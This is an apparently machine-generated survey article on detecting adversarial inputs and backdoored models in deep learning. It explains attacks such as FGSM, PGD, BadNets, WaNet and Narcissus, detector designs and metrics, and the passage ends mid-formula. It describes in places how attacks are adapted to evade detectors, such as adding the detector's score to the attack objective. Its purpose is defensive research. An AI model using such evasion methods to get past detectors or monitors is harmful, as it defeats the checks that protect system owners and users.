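# Vulnerability detection for deep learning systems: how attacked inputs and compromised models are identified

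## What is attacked, what is inspected and how a detector is scored

A deep learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, numerical parameters that a training procedure fits to a large set of examples. Most of the research uses image classifiers, which take the pixels of a picture and return one label from a fixed list, with a degree of confidence. A language model takes text and continues it. An attacker can make either kind of system go wrong by tampering with an input before it reaches the trained model, slipping tampered examples into the training data, or editing the weights.

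Vulnerability detection is a class of defences that check whether an attacker has tampered with an input, a training sample or a trained model, or could easily do so. The term also refers to the search for bugs in program code, which is a separate field. A detector gives each item a score and flags the item when the score passes a threshold.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists four goals for a defender: detecting an attack, working out what triggers it, repairing the model and certifying it. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tabulates the field by what each procedure returns, which is the easiest way to tell the procedures apart. A detector returns a verdict, a removal method takes a suspect model and returns a cleaned one, and certification returns a proof that no attack from some restricted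 family can succeed. The methods are often used in sequence, since the owner of a flagged model can either discard it or try to clean it.

Robust training is the main rival to detection where doctored inputs are concerned. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

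Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input with correct label $y$, $L$ is the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is) and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The inner step finds the most damaging change, and the outer step adjusts the weights until even that change does little harm. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Accuracy this low explains much of the appeal of detection, which can leave the model fragile as long as the attack is caught. The survey *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) also divides defenses into robust classification and anomaly detection.

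### An altered input and an altered model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, at the time of use, so that an unaltered model gives a wrong output. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the day, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moved the value in that direction by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

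They explain this by considering a unit in the network that adds up $n$ input values, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If the attacker changes every value by $\varepsilon$, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative, the sum increases by $\varepsilon m n$. Each change is small, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why ordinary testing rarely reveals the problem.

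A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a pattern of pixels or a phrase in a prompt. The standard example comes from *BadNets* (2017), which studied models bought from an untrustworthy trainer. The researchers took a network that finds and reads US traffic signs and added pictures to its training data of stop signs that had a small yellow square, bomb or flower near the bottom and were relabelled as speed-limit signs. The resulting networks read clean signs about as well as an honestly trained one, but classified more than 90% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

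A buyer would normally test such a network on held-out pictures and accept it if it was accurate enough. That test cannot reveal the backdoor, because none of the held-out pictures has the sticker.

Adversarial examples and backdoors call for different kinds of detection, largely because the fault lies in different places. Almost every undefended classifier has adversarial examples, so finding some in a given model is not very informative, and it is more useful to check whether a particular input is one. A backdoor is a property of a particular model, so a defender can look for it before any trigger arrives. Similar weaknesses, called natural trojans, can also arise in ordinary training without an attacker. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies adversarial examples as "evasion", which happens once a model is in service, and planting backdoors through training data as "poisoning",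 which happens during training. Its list of attacks on generative systems such as language models also includes backdoor poisoning.

### Inputs, training sets and models

In the table by Wu and colleagues, detectors for these two threats fall into three groups according to what they inspect.

| Object inspected | When | What the detector needs | Verdict | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
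| A single input | While the model is in use | The input, and usually the model's outputs or internal activity | Attacked or clean | Adversarial examples, inputs that carry a trigger |
| A training set | Before training, or before release | The samples and labels, often with a model trained on them | A clean part and a suspicious part | Poisoned samples |
| A trained model | Before deployment | The weights, or at least the ability to send queries, and often some clean samples | Backdoored or clean | Backdoors |

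A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has altered or added, often to plant a backdoor. The last two rows therefore cover the same attack at different stages, and which stage a defender can inspect depends on their access. A company that gathers its own data can inspect that data. Someone who downloads a finished model from a public repository usually has only the weights. A customer who pays for access through an interface has neither the data nor the weights.

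These positions are usually called white-box access, which means being able to read the weights, and black-box access, which means only sending inputs and seeing outputs. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms more broadly. Its white-box defender also has the training data and the details of the training procedure, and everything between the two extremes is grey-box. White-box access allows weight analysis, which judges a model from statistics of its parameters without running it. It also makes trigger inversion, the search for an input pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor, much easier. The search is faster when the defender can compute gradients, which measure how each small change in the input would change the output.

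Abad and colleagues note that the literature usually assumes the defender has a set of trustworthy clean samples that were not used in training. This assumption is reasonable for photographs of traffic signs but harder to justify for a downloaded model whose makers never described their data.

A detector that screens inputs also has to be fast because a user is waiting for the result, whereas a scan of a training set or a model can run for hours before the system is deployed.

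Detectors at each position also miss some attacks. Adversarial examples do not change the training set or the weights, so only a detector that sees the input can catch one. Direct edits to the weights leave no trace in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an attacker plants a backdoor by flipping a single bit of the model in the memory of the machine that runs it. A scan of the model file before deployment would miss this attack because the bit has not yet been flipped.

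### The usual attacks on inputs

Calling an adversarial example a "slight" change requires a measure of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between two pictures treated as lists of numbers, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. None of them matches human perception exactly. Most tests set a maximum distance $\varepsilon$, called the budget, and count any wrongly labelled picture within that distance of the original as a success for the attacker.

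Four attacks recur in tests of detectors. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one that produced the gibbon. It takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, and after each one a projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the permitted region around $x$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

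Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as a sign that a gradient-based attacker would do little better with another method, and PGD became the default attack.

The Carlini–Wagner attack drops the fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

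over changes $\delta$ that leave a valid picture, where $f$ is zero or below exactly when the model gives the label $t$ that the attacker wants. In their main version

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

with $Z(x')_i$ the model's raw score for class $i$. A search over $c$ finds the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the wrong label must be. At zero the altered picture sits barely across the boundary between two classes, while a larger value pushes it well inside. This matters for detection, since a detector tuned to inputs that only just cross a boundary may miss the confident ones. Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a way of retraining networks that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Theirs succeeded on every picture.

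AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noticed that many defences looked strong only because evaluators had run PGD with a poor step size, or because the gradient vanished when the model was very confident. Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that avoids the vanishing gradient. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, already existed. FAB uses gradients to look for small changes, and Square Attack uses only queries. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

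These four attacks target the classifier, and their published formulas have no term for a detector. A test that uses them unchanged therefore evaluates the detector only against fixed attacks, which are designed without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector to fool both it and the classifier, for example by adding the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises. The same detector can perform very differently under the two kinds of test.

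### The usual backdoor attacks

Most backdoor tests plant the backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker picks a target label and applies the trigger to some training images, and the model learns the backdoor when the victim trains it on them. In dirty-label poisoning, those images come from other classes and the attacker changes their labels to the target. In clean-label poisoning, the images belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct.

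Dirty-label attacks work very well but look odd to anyone who checks the data, which now contain stop signs labelled as speed limits. Clean-label attacks pass such a check but are much harder to carry out. A picture of a cat labelled "cat" has many features besides the trigger that predict the label, and the model tends to learn those instead. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that the naive version, which adds an arbitrary trigger to correctly labelled pictures, had to poison roughly 70% of the target class on CIFAR-10 before it worked.

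The BadNets attack replaces a small patch of a picture with a fixed pattern and changes the picture's label. On handwritten digits, one bright pixel in the corner was enough. *BadNets*, the traffic-sign paper, reports that this trigger failed on at most 0.09% of pictures that contained it and that the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

Blended, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), spreads the trigger over the whole picture. It mixes a key image $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into the original:

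$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

The attacker can keep $\alpha$ low in the training data, which a person might inspect, and raise it later when using the backdoor. In a face-recognition test, 115 poisoned samples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time.

The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a fixed, smooth distortion that bends the image slightly without adding anything to it. The attacker controls training and also shows the network images with other, random distortions and correct labels, so that only the chosen distortion sets off the backdoor. People asked to tell doctored images from clean ones were wrong 28% of the time with WaNet and 7.4% of the time with a patch.

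Narcissus is the clean-label attack of the four. Zeng and colleagues optimise its trigger on a stand-in model until the pattern points towards the inside of the target class, so that to a network it resembles an exaggerated version of that class. The attacker needs samples from the target class and some loosely related public images, but no access to the rest of the training data. Altering 0.05% of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, caused 85.81% of triggered pictures to be classified as the target class, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label methods. The first version of the trigger left fine-grained traces that a simple frequency check detected. Zeng and colleagues then restricted the trigger to low frequencies, and the check no longer worked reliably, which makes this a small example of an adaptive backdoor attack.

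### Four datasets

Tests of image detectors draw on a handful of public collections:

- MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits in ten classes, in grey and only 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of animals and vehicles, also in ten classes, in colour and 32 by 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-100 keeps the size and number of the pictures and divides them among 100 classes, which leaves 500 training examples for each.
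- ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at the resolution of ordinary pictures.

Most studies use the small datasets, and scanning a model trained on a larger one can take much more computation. A scanner that searches for a possible trigger one class at a time must run ten searches on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet-1K, where the images also have many more pixels.

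### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Two numbers describe the attack and say nothing yet about the detector. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the output the attacker wants. For a backdoor with trigger operation $T$ and target label $t$, Abbasi and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = t\right]$$

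A backdoor is dangerous when both are high, because the model then passes inspection and still responds to the trigger. When an input detector is in place, the attacker cares about the share of attacked inputs that both fool the model and evade the detector.

The detector has two numbers of its own. Its true positive rate is the share of attacked items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. If $s$ is the score and $\tau$ the threshold,

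$$\mathrm{TPR} = \Pr[s > \tau \mid \text{attacked}], \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \Pr[s > \tau \mid \text{clean}]$$

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it flag more attacked items (true positives) but also more clean ones (false positives). To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a random attacked item above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

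The AUC is convenient, but a detector with a high AUC can still fail in use. For example, a detector that ranks every attacked item above 99% of the clean ones and below the remaining 1% has an AUC of 0.99, but it catches no attacked items at any threshold that keeps the false positive rate under 1%. The true positive rate at a stated, low false positive rate is therefore more useful to someone who has to run the detector.

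How low a detector's false positive rate needs to be depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 100,000 inputs reach a system and 100 of them are attacked. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones from the 99,900 clean inputs, so about 8% of its alarms are correct. On a laboratory test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

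Higher sensitivity would not help much here. If the detector caught all 100 attacks at the same false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only to about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 47%, even if the detector still missed ten attacks.

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the detector is inspecting training data, a live input or a trained model. If a poisoner has altered 25 pictures in a training set of 50,000 (0.05%), a detector with a 1% false positive rate will also flag about 500 clean ones. The owner can drop every flagged picture and train on the remaining 49,500 or so, probably without making the model much worse. A false alarm on a live input turns away a legitimate user or sends the case to a human reviewer. A false alarm on a trained model may mean discarding something that took weeks to build.

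## Detecting perturbed inputs: tests on fixed attacks

Most early detectors for adversarial examples used one of three signals. MagNet (2017) uses reconstruction error, flagging any input that a network trained to rebuild clean pictures rebuilds badly. Feature squeezing (2018) runs the classifier on an input and on a simplified copy, with fewer colours or some smoothing, and flags the input if the two answers disagree. The third signal is hidden activations, the values that a network computes between its input and its output. In *DLA* (2019), Sperl, Kao and colleagues trained a second network to recognise attacks from these values and applied it to images, text and audio. By then Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten early detectors with attacks designed against them, but all three signals remain in use.

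### The common test design

To test a new detector, researchers usually take a trained classifier, freeze it, and run a standard attack such as PGD on hundreds or thousands of inputs, often keeping only the results that fool the classifier. They mix these with clean inputs, typically in equal numbers, and report how well the detector's scores separate the two groups. If the detector needs training, they train it on other inputs attacked in the same way.

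In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) attacked a small CIFAR-10 classifier in six ways. For each input, they recorded which units became active and represented them as a graph, with the classifier's weights on the edges. They then trained a second network to distinguish the graphs of clean inputs from those of attacked inputs. For each attack, they used 800 graphs of each kind for training and 200 of each for testing. The AUC was above 0.99 for every attack, and the true positive rate was between 89% and 99% at a 1% false positive rate.

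The set-up probably helped the detector. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly ten times the limit of 8/255 common on CIFAR-10, and larger changes generally leave larger traces. Ben Hmida and Khan describe the higher limit as a stress test. There were only 200 clean test pictures, so a 1% false positive rate amounts to two pictures. The method is also too slow to screen live inputs because extracting one graph from the image classifier took 16 to 21 seconds.

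A good score on this kind of test shows that the attack changes what the detector measures in a way that ordinary variation among the test's clean inputs does not. This makes it a useful first test, since a detector that fails it is hardly worth testing further. The test does not cover adaptive attacks, and Ben Hmida and Khan state that they did not try any. Using equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs also inflates precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacked.

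Researchers can make a fixed-attack test harder by changing the attack, the source of clean data or the network after they have built the detector. Ben Hmida and Khan trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, then did the reverse, and accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%. The gaps between the scores suggest that each test used only about 30 attacked pictures, so small differences mean little.

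### A sparse autoencoder inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and answers in text. An attacker can make the model describe something that is not there by slightly altering the picture. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, which detects such pictures by monitoring the model's hidden activations, without changing its weights.

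A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input after passing it through a very wide layer in which only a few units may be active at once. In the usual form, it turns a vector $h$ of hidden activations into

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\, a + b_d$$

where TopK keeps the largest few entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e, W_d$ and the offsets $b_e, b_d$ so that $\hat{h}$ comes close to $h$. Because so few units can be active, each tends to specialise in one recurring pattern, and researchers call the units features. The autoencoders in SAEgis have 32,768 features, of which 64 may be active at a time. The researchers trained them on 500,000 samples from a general image-and-text dataset, using activations from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model.

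The next step finds the features that respond to attacks. The model represents a picture as a series of vectors called image tokens, each covering a patch of it. If $a_{i,t}(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$ of picture $x$, the feature's score on that picture is

$$\mathrm{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x) \cdot \log\left(1 + |\{t : a_{i,t}(x) > 0\}|\right)$$

The first factor is the feature's peak strength, and the second grows with the number of tokens where the feature is active. The logarithm keeps features that are active everywhere from outranking strong local ones. The researchers averaged this score separately over 100 attacked pictures and 800 clean ones, then kept the 256 features with the largest difference between the two averages.

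For each new picture, the detector counts how many of these 256 features are active at each token and averages the count over all tokens. The researchers set the threshold at the average that only 2% of another 100 clean pictures exceed. They use no attacked pictures to set it, which is realistic because a defender rarely knows which attacks will come. With only 100 pictures, though, the threshold depends on the two or three highest averages.

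The single-layer version of SAEgis uses one autoencoder, where visual information passes into the language part of the model. The full version averages the counts from that autoencoder and two others, one in the first block of the vision part and one in a later block. Early layers mostly encode edges and textures, while later ones encode content, so an attack that is hard to detect at one depth may be detectable at another.

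The tests used two collections of natural images, NIPS17 and LLaVA, and one of medical images. Each test had 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The attacks were SSA-CWA, from 2023, and two stronger ones from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. In the in-domain setting, the researchers chose features and tested the detector on the same collection and attack. In the cross-domain setting, they tested it on a different collection from the one used to choose features. In the cross-attack setting, they chose features using SSA-CWA and tested the detector on the two newer attacks.

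The table gives average precision, recall (the true positive rate) and F1, which combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, in whole percentages. One rival detector in the table, "dense", compares a picture's hidden activations with the average for clean pictures and the average for attacked ones. The other, PIP, gives the model an irrelevant question about the picture and classifies the resulting attention pattern.

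| Detector | In-domain | Cross-domain | Cross-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, one layer | 98 / 90 / 94 | 93 / 85 / 88 | 95 / 41 / 56 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 98 / 97 / 97 | 93 / 96 / 94 | 99 / 96 / 97 |
| Dense, three layers | 98 / 99 / 98 | 71 / 100 / 82 | 99 / 97 / 98 |
| PIP | 98 / 92 / 95 | 97 / 70 / 79 | 98 / 83 / 89 |

Using layers at several depths seems to help the detector transfer from one attack to another more than using sparse features does, since the dense detector does just as well when it also uses three layers. In the first vision block, all three attacks activate many of the same features, but SSA-CWA shares fewer and fewer with the other two deeper in the model. The sparse features do help when the pictures change, with SAEgis reaching an F1 of 94% compared with 82% for the dense detector.

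The cross-attack result also covers a narrower range of attacks than it appears to, because M-Attack and FOA-Attack activate almost identical sets of features. The test therefore comes close to trying the same change of attack twice. The researchers also chose the layers and the number of features using FOA-Attack in the transfer from NIPS17 to medical images, one of the twelve combinations in the cross-domain average.

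### When the attack changes

How much a detector's performance drops on a new attack depends largely on how similar that attack is to the one it was trained on. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested this with CLIP-type models, which score how well a picture matches a text. Their detector compares a picture with a fixed set of general phrases and condenses the match scores into 43 numbers. These describe, among other things, how the scores are spread over seven categories of phrase, how far they differ from the scores of clean pictures, and how much they change when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the picture as clean or attacked.

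The detector's AUC, averaged over three datasets, three models and four attacks, was 0.985 when it was trained on the attack used to test it and 0.948 when it was trained only on PGD. Against AutoAttack, which contains two versions of PGD, the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.984 to 0.968. It fell more, from 0.996 to 0.928, against an attack that bends the image instead of changing pixel values one by one.

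Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried a much simpler check, which uses only the model's confidence in its top label. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, its AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.91, well below that of the full detector. On Tiny-ImageNet with one of the three models, however, its AUC was at least 0.994 on every attack. A near-perfect result on a fixed attack may therefore be due more to how easy the attack's trace is to detect than to the quality of the detector.

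Attacks on text differ from one another more than most attacks on images do. An attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, so the usual methods swap words for near-synonyms or introduce spelling errors. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests detection only on word swaps, on the grounds that spell-checkers often catch spelling errors. Tuck and Verma (2025) tested detection of both kinds of attack in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*.

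GPS first ranks the words of a text by how strongly the classifier's output depends on them, using gradients. It then hides the top 20 one at a time and measures how far the classifier's internal summary of the text, a vector $e$, moves in each case:

$$s_k = 1 - \cos\left(e(\text{text}),\; e(\text{text with word } k \text{ hidden})\right)$$

The average movement was about 0.028 in attacked texts, twice as much as in clean ones. Hiding random words gave almost the same ratio, so the instability seems to affect the whole text and not just the altered words. A small network takes the importance and movement of each word, in order, and classifies the text as attacked or clean. The detector was still more accurate when the hidden words were chosen by gradient than when they were chosen at random.

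TextFooler and BERT-Attack swap words, and DeepWordBug introduces spelling errors. Tuck and Verma trained GPS on one of these attacks at a time, using film and business reviews, and tested it on all three. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack | Tested on DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.875 | 0.844 | 0.862 |
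| DeepWordBug | 0.875 | 0.649 | 0.943 |

The fair comparison is within each column, between a detector trained on the attack being tested and one trained on a different attack. Training on a different attack usually lowers F1 by less than 0.1. The exception is the detector trained on DeepWordBug's spelling errors and tested on BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to pick replacements that fit the context. Its F1 of 0.649 is slightly below the 0.667 that a detector would get on a balanced test set by flagging every text. Tuck and Verma attribute this to DeepWordBug being the weakest of the three attacks, and suggest that detectors transfer poorly from weak attacks to strong ones.

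### When the clean data change

New clean data can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as a new attack, often by causing false alarms. Each SAEgis test used 100 clean and 100 attacked pictures, so the number of false alarms can be calculated from the precision and recall. With three layers, SAEgis flagged about the intended 2% of clean pictures when they came from the same collection as the pictures used to set the threshold. It flagged about 8% on average when they came from another collection. The worst result was 22 of the 100 clean pictures, when the features and threshold came from medical images and the test pictures came from NIPS17. In the earlier example with 99,900 clean inputs, a rise from 2% to 8% would increase the number of false alarms from about 2,000 to about 8,000.

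The competing detectors did worse. After the researchers had set up the three-layer dense detector on medical images, it wrongly flagged at least 95 of the 100 clean LLaVA pictures in the tests with M-Attack and FOA-Attack. PIP caught only 28% to 48% of the attacked LLaVA pictures.

Some of this damage is probably easy to repair. In one failure, clean pictures from the new collection activated more of the chosen features than the old ones had, and in another they activated fewer. In both cases, an operator could recompute the threshold using clean pictures from the new collection. This would not help in a third failure, where the attack changed, because the counts for clean and attacked pictures overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

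The effect is larger in audio. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, studied speaker verification, in which a system decides whether a recording matches the voice of an enrolled person. They built a collection of about 630,000 attacked recordings, most of them played through a loudspeaker and recorded again on a phone. They started with a one-class detector, which trains only on genuine speech. It learns a sphere that encloses the genuine recordings in a space of audio features and flags anything outside it. The detector therefore isn't tied to any particular attack, but it depends heavily on what genuine speech sounds like.

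When trained on audiobooks, the detector wrongly flagged 8.0% of other genuine audiobook recordings and 65.7% of genuine YouTube speech, which has background noise and several speakers. Wang and colleagues then added genuine YouTube speech to the training data, pulled the two spheres together, and trained the detector to keep the information from different layers of the audio model distinct. The final version has an AUC of 0.95 and an equal error rate of 11.2%, meaning that at one threshold it misses about 11% of attacks and wrongly flags about 11% of genuine recordings. It still wrongly flags 19.9% of the genuine YouTube speech.

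GPS lost only 0.02 to 0.03 in F1 when Tuck and Verma moved it between film reviews and business reviews. The change of dataset is mild, as both consist of English reviews that the classifier labels positive or negative.

### When the network changes

A detector that uses hidden activations depends on the network that produces them, so an operator who upgrades the classifier may also have to replace the detector. This dependence varies between detectors. GPS measures relative movements instead of raw activations, and its F1 fell by at most 0.025 when Tuck and Verma moved it between two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) was trained on attacks against one image classifier, ResNet18. On three attacks that were not in its training data, its accuracy was 93.5% to 97.5% for ResNet18 and 87% to 95% for a different network.

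Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, designed a detector specifically to survive such a change. It takes the activations at four depths of an image classifier and converts each set into a vector of 128 numbers. These four vectors $v_1,\dots,v_4$ are the nodes of a small graph. The strength of the link between two nodes depends on how similar they are:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(0, \cos(v_i, v_j)) + \mathbb{1}[i=j]}{\sum_n \left(\max(0, \cos(v_i, v_n)) + \mathbb{1}[i=n]\right)}$$

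The symbol $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ equals 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so every node also has a link to itself. The detector recomputes these links for each picture. Then, in two rounds, each node combines its vector with a weighted average of the others. A final small network takes a summary of the nodes, the link strengths and a measure of how much linked nodes differ, and returns the score. Training uses clean pictures and PGD examples made against the old classifier.

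When a new classifier arrives, Vashagh and Razavi-Far freeze the graph part and the final network. They train only new conversions from activations to nodes, plus a correction that uses the old classifier's nodes for the same picture:

$$\tilde{v}_i^{\,\text{new}} = v_i^{\,\text{new}} + 0.1\,\tanh\left(R_i(v_i^{\,\text{new}}, v_i^{\,\text{old}})\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is a small trained network, and the $\tanh$ limits the correction to 0.1 in each coordinate. The drawback is that the old classifier must run alongside the new one whenever the detector is in use.

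The tests of GraphRectify covered three changes of network on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers cut from street photographs. The share of the new training data available to the detector ranged from 1% to 100%. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and variants of two other standard attacks, all with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the average AUC for the old detector without adaptation, a fresh detector trained on the new network, and GraphRectify.

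| Change of network | Old detector, unadapted | Fresh detector | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to ResNet34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
| ResNet34 to ResNet18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| ResNet18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |
| All three | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |

GraphRectify's gain over a fresh detector comes mostly from SVHN, where its AUC is 0.938 against 0.819. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.915 against 0.897. GraphRectify does worse than a fresh detector on average on STL-10, and also when only 1% of the new data is available, which is when an operator would most want to reuse an old detector. The fresh detectors were trained for only 100 update steps at most on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and might have done better with more.

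GraphRectify's scores are not directly comparable with the others in this section. The detector was trained on fixed PGD, but every attack in the final tests was also designed to lower the detector's score. This probably explains why some values in the table are below 0.5, the level of guessing. For comparison, the response-profile detector's average AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from about 0.99 for three fixed attacks to 0.79 when Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed the same kinds of attack at the detector too.

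## Detecting perturbed inputs: tests in which the attacker knows the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors proposed in seven papers over the previous year. They ran the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists, so this test is the same as one with a fixed attack. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has to develop the attack on a copy they train themselves. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.

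All ten detectors failed against the perfect-knowledge attacker. On CIFAR-10, the images that got past them looked the same as the originals. On MNIST, getting past two of the detectors required changes so large that a person might begin to notice them.

Six of the ten detectors also did much worse than their inventors believed when the attacker did not know about them, often because the inventors had tried only weak attacks. One detector, which uses the classifier's hidden activations, caught 99% of the pictures made with FGSM and another simple method. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean pictures.

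Another detector worked on MNIST because of the blank border around the digits. The border pixels of a clean image are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks happened to change them slightly. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the detector could not tell clean ones from attacked ones.

The detector that held up best also shows how a weak adaptive attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. It runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and flags an input if the answers vary. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it, the detector still caught 60% of the attacked pictures. They found that their attack's objective was so badly scaled that the optimiser made little progress. After they rebuilt the objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

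Carlini and Wagner asked anyone proposing a detector to show that a strong attack designed against it fails, to report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and to release the code, which was missing for seven of the ten detectors they tested. This made inventors responsible for showing that their detectors work, but some still do not do so, as the NeuroTrace tests of 2026 show. A review covered later counts how many papers on backdoor defences include an adaptive attack.

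The four detectors below date from 2026, and their developers tested each one against adaptive attacks. Developers have less reason than outsiders to keep improving an attack that fails against their own detector.

### Comparing a batch of inputs with clean data

Detecting a single adversarial example is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, according to a proof covered later. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tests inputs in batches to try to avoid this difficulty. The detector uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data plausibly come from the same source.

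The defender keeps a reference set $X$ of clean inputs, collects a batch $Y$ of incoming ones and computes a statistic $T(X,Y)$ that grows with the difference between the sets. Even two clean sets differ a little, so the defender needs to know how large $T$ can get by chance. A permutation test estimates this by pooling the two sets, splitting the pool at random into new sets of the same sizes and recomputing $T$. USAD repeats the random split 100 times and raises an alarm if the original $T$ is above the 95th percentile of the recomputed values.

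If $Y$ comes from the same source as $X$, the original split is like any other random split, so the false positive rate is about 5% whichever statistic the test uses. This rate is per batch, so a stream of 100,000 clean inputs, divided into 2,000 batches of 50, would produce about 100 false alarms.

One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated was also a two-sample test. It failed to detect a set of 100 attacked MNIST pictures and a set of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. USAD compares the classifier's features, which are the activations in its second-to-last layer, and uses two new statistics.

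The first statistic measures how widely the features spread. If $f(z)$ is the feature vector of input $z$ and $\ell$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones, the spread of a set $Z$ and the resulting statistic are

$$\hat V(Z) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|(|Z|-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \ell\left(f(z_i), f(z_j)\right), \qquad \mathrm{VD} = \left(\hat V(X) - \hat V(Y)\right)^2$$

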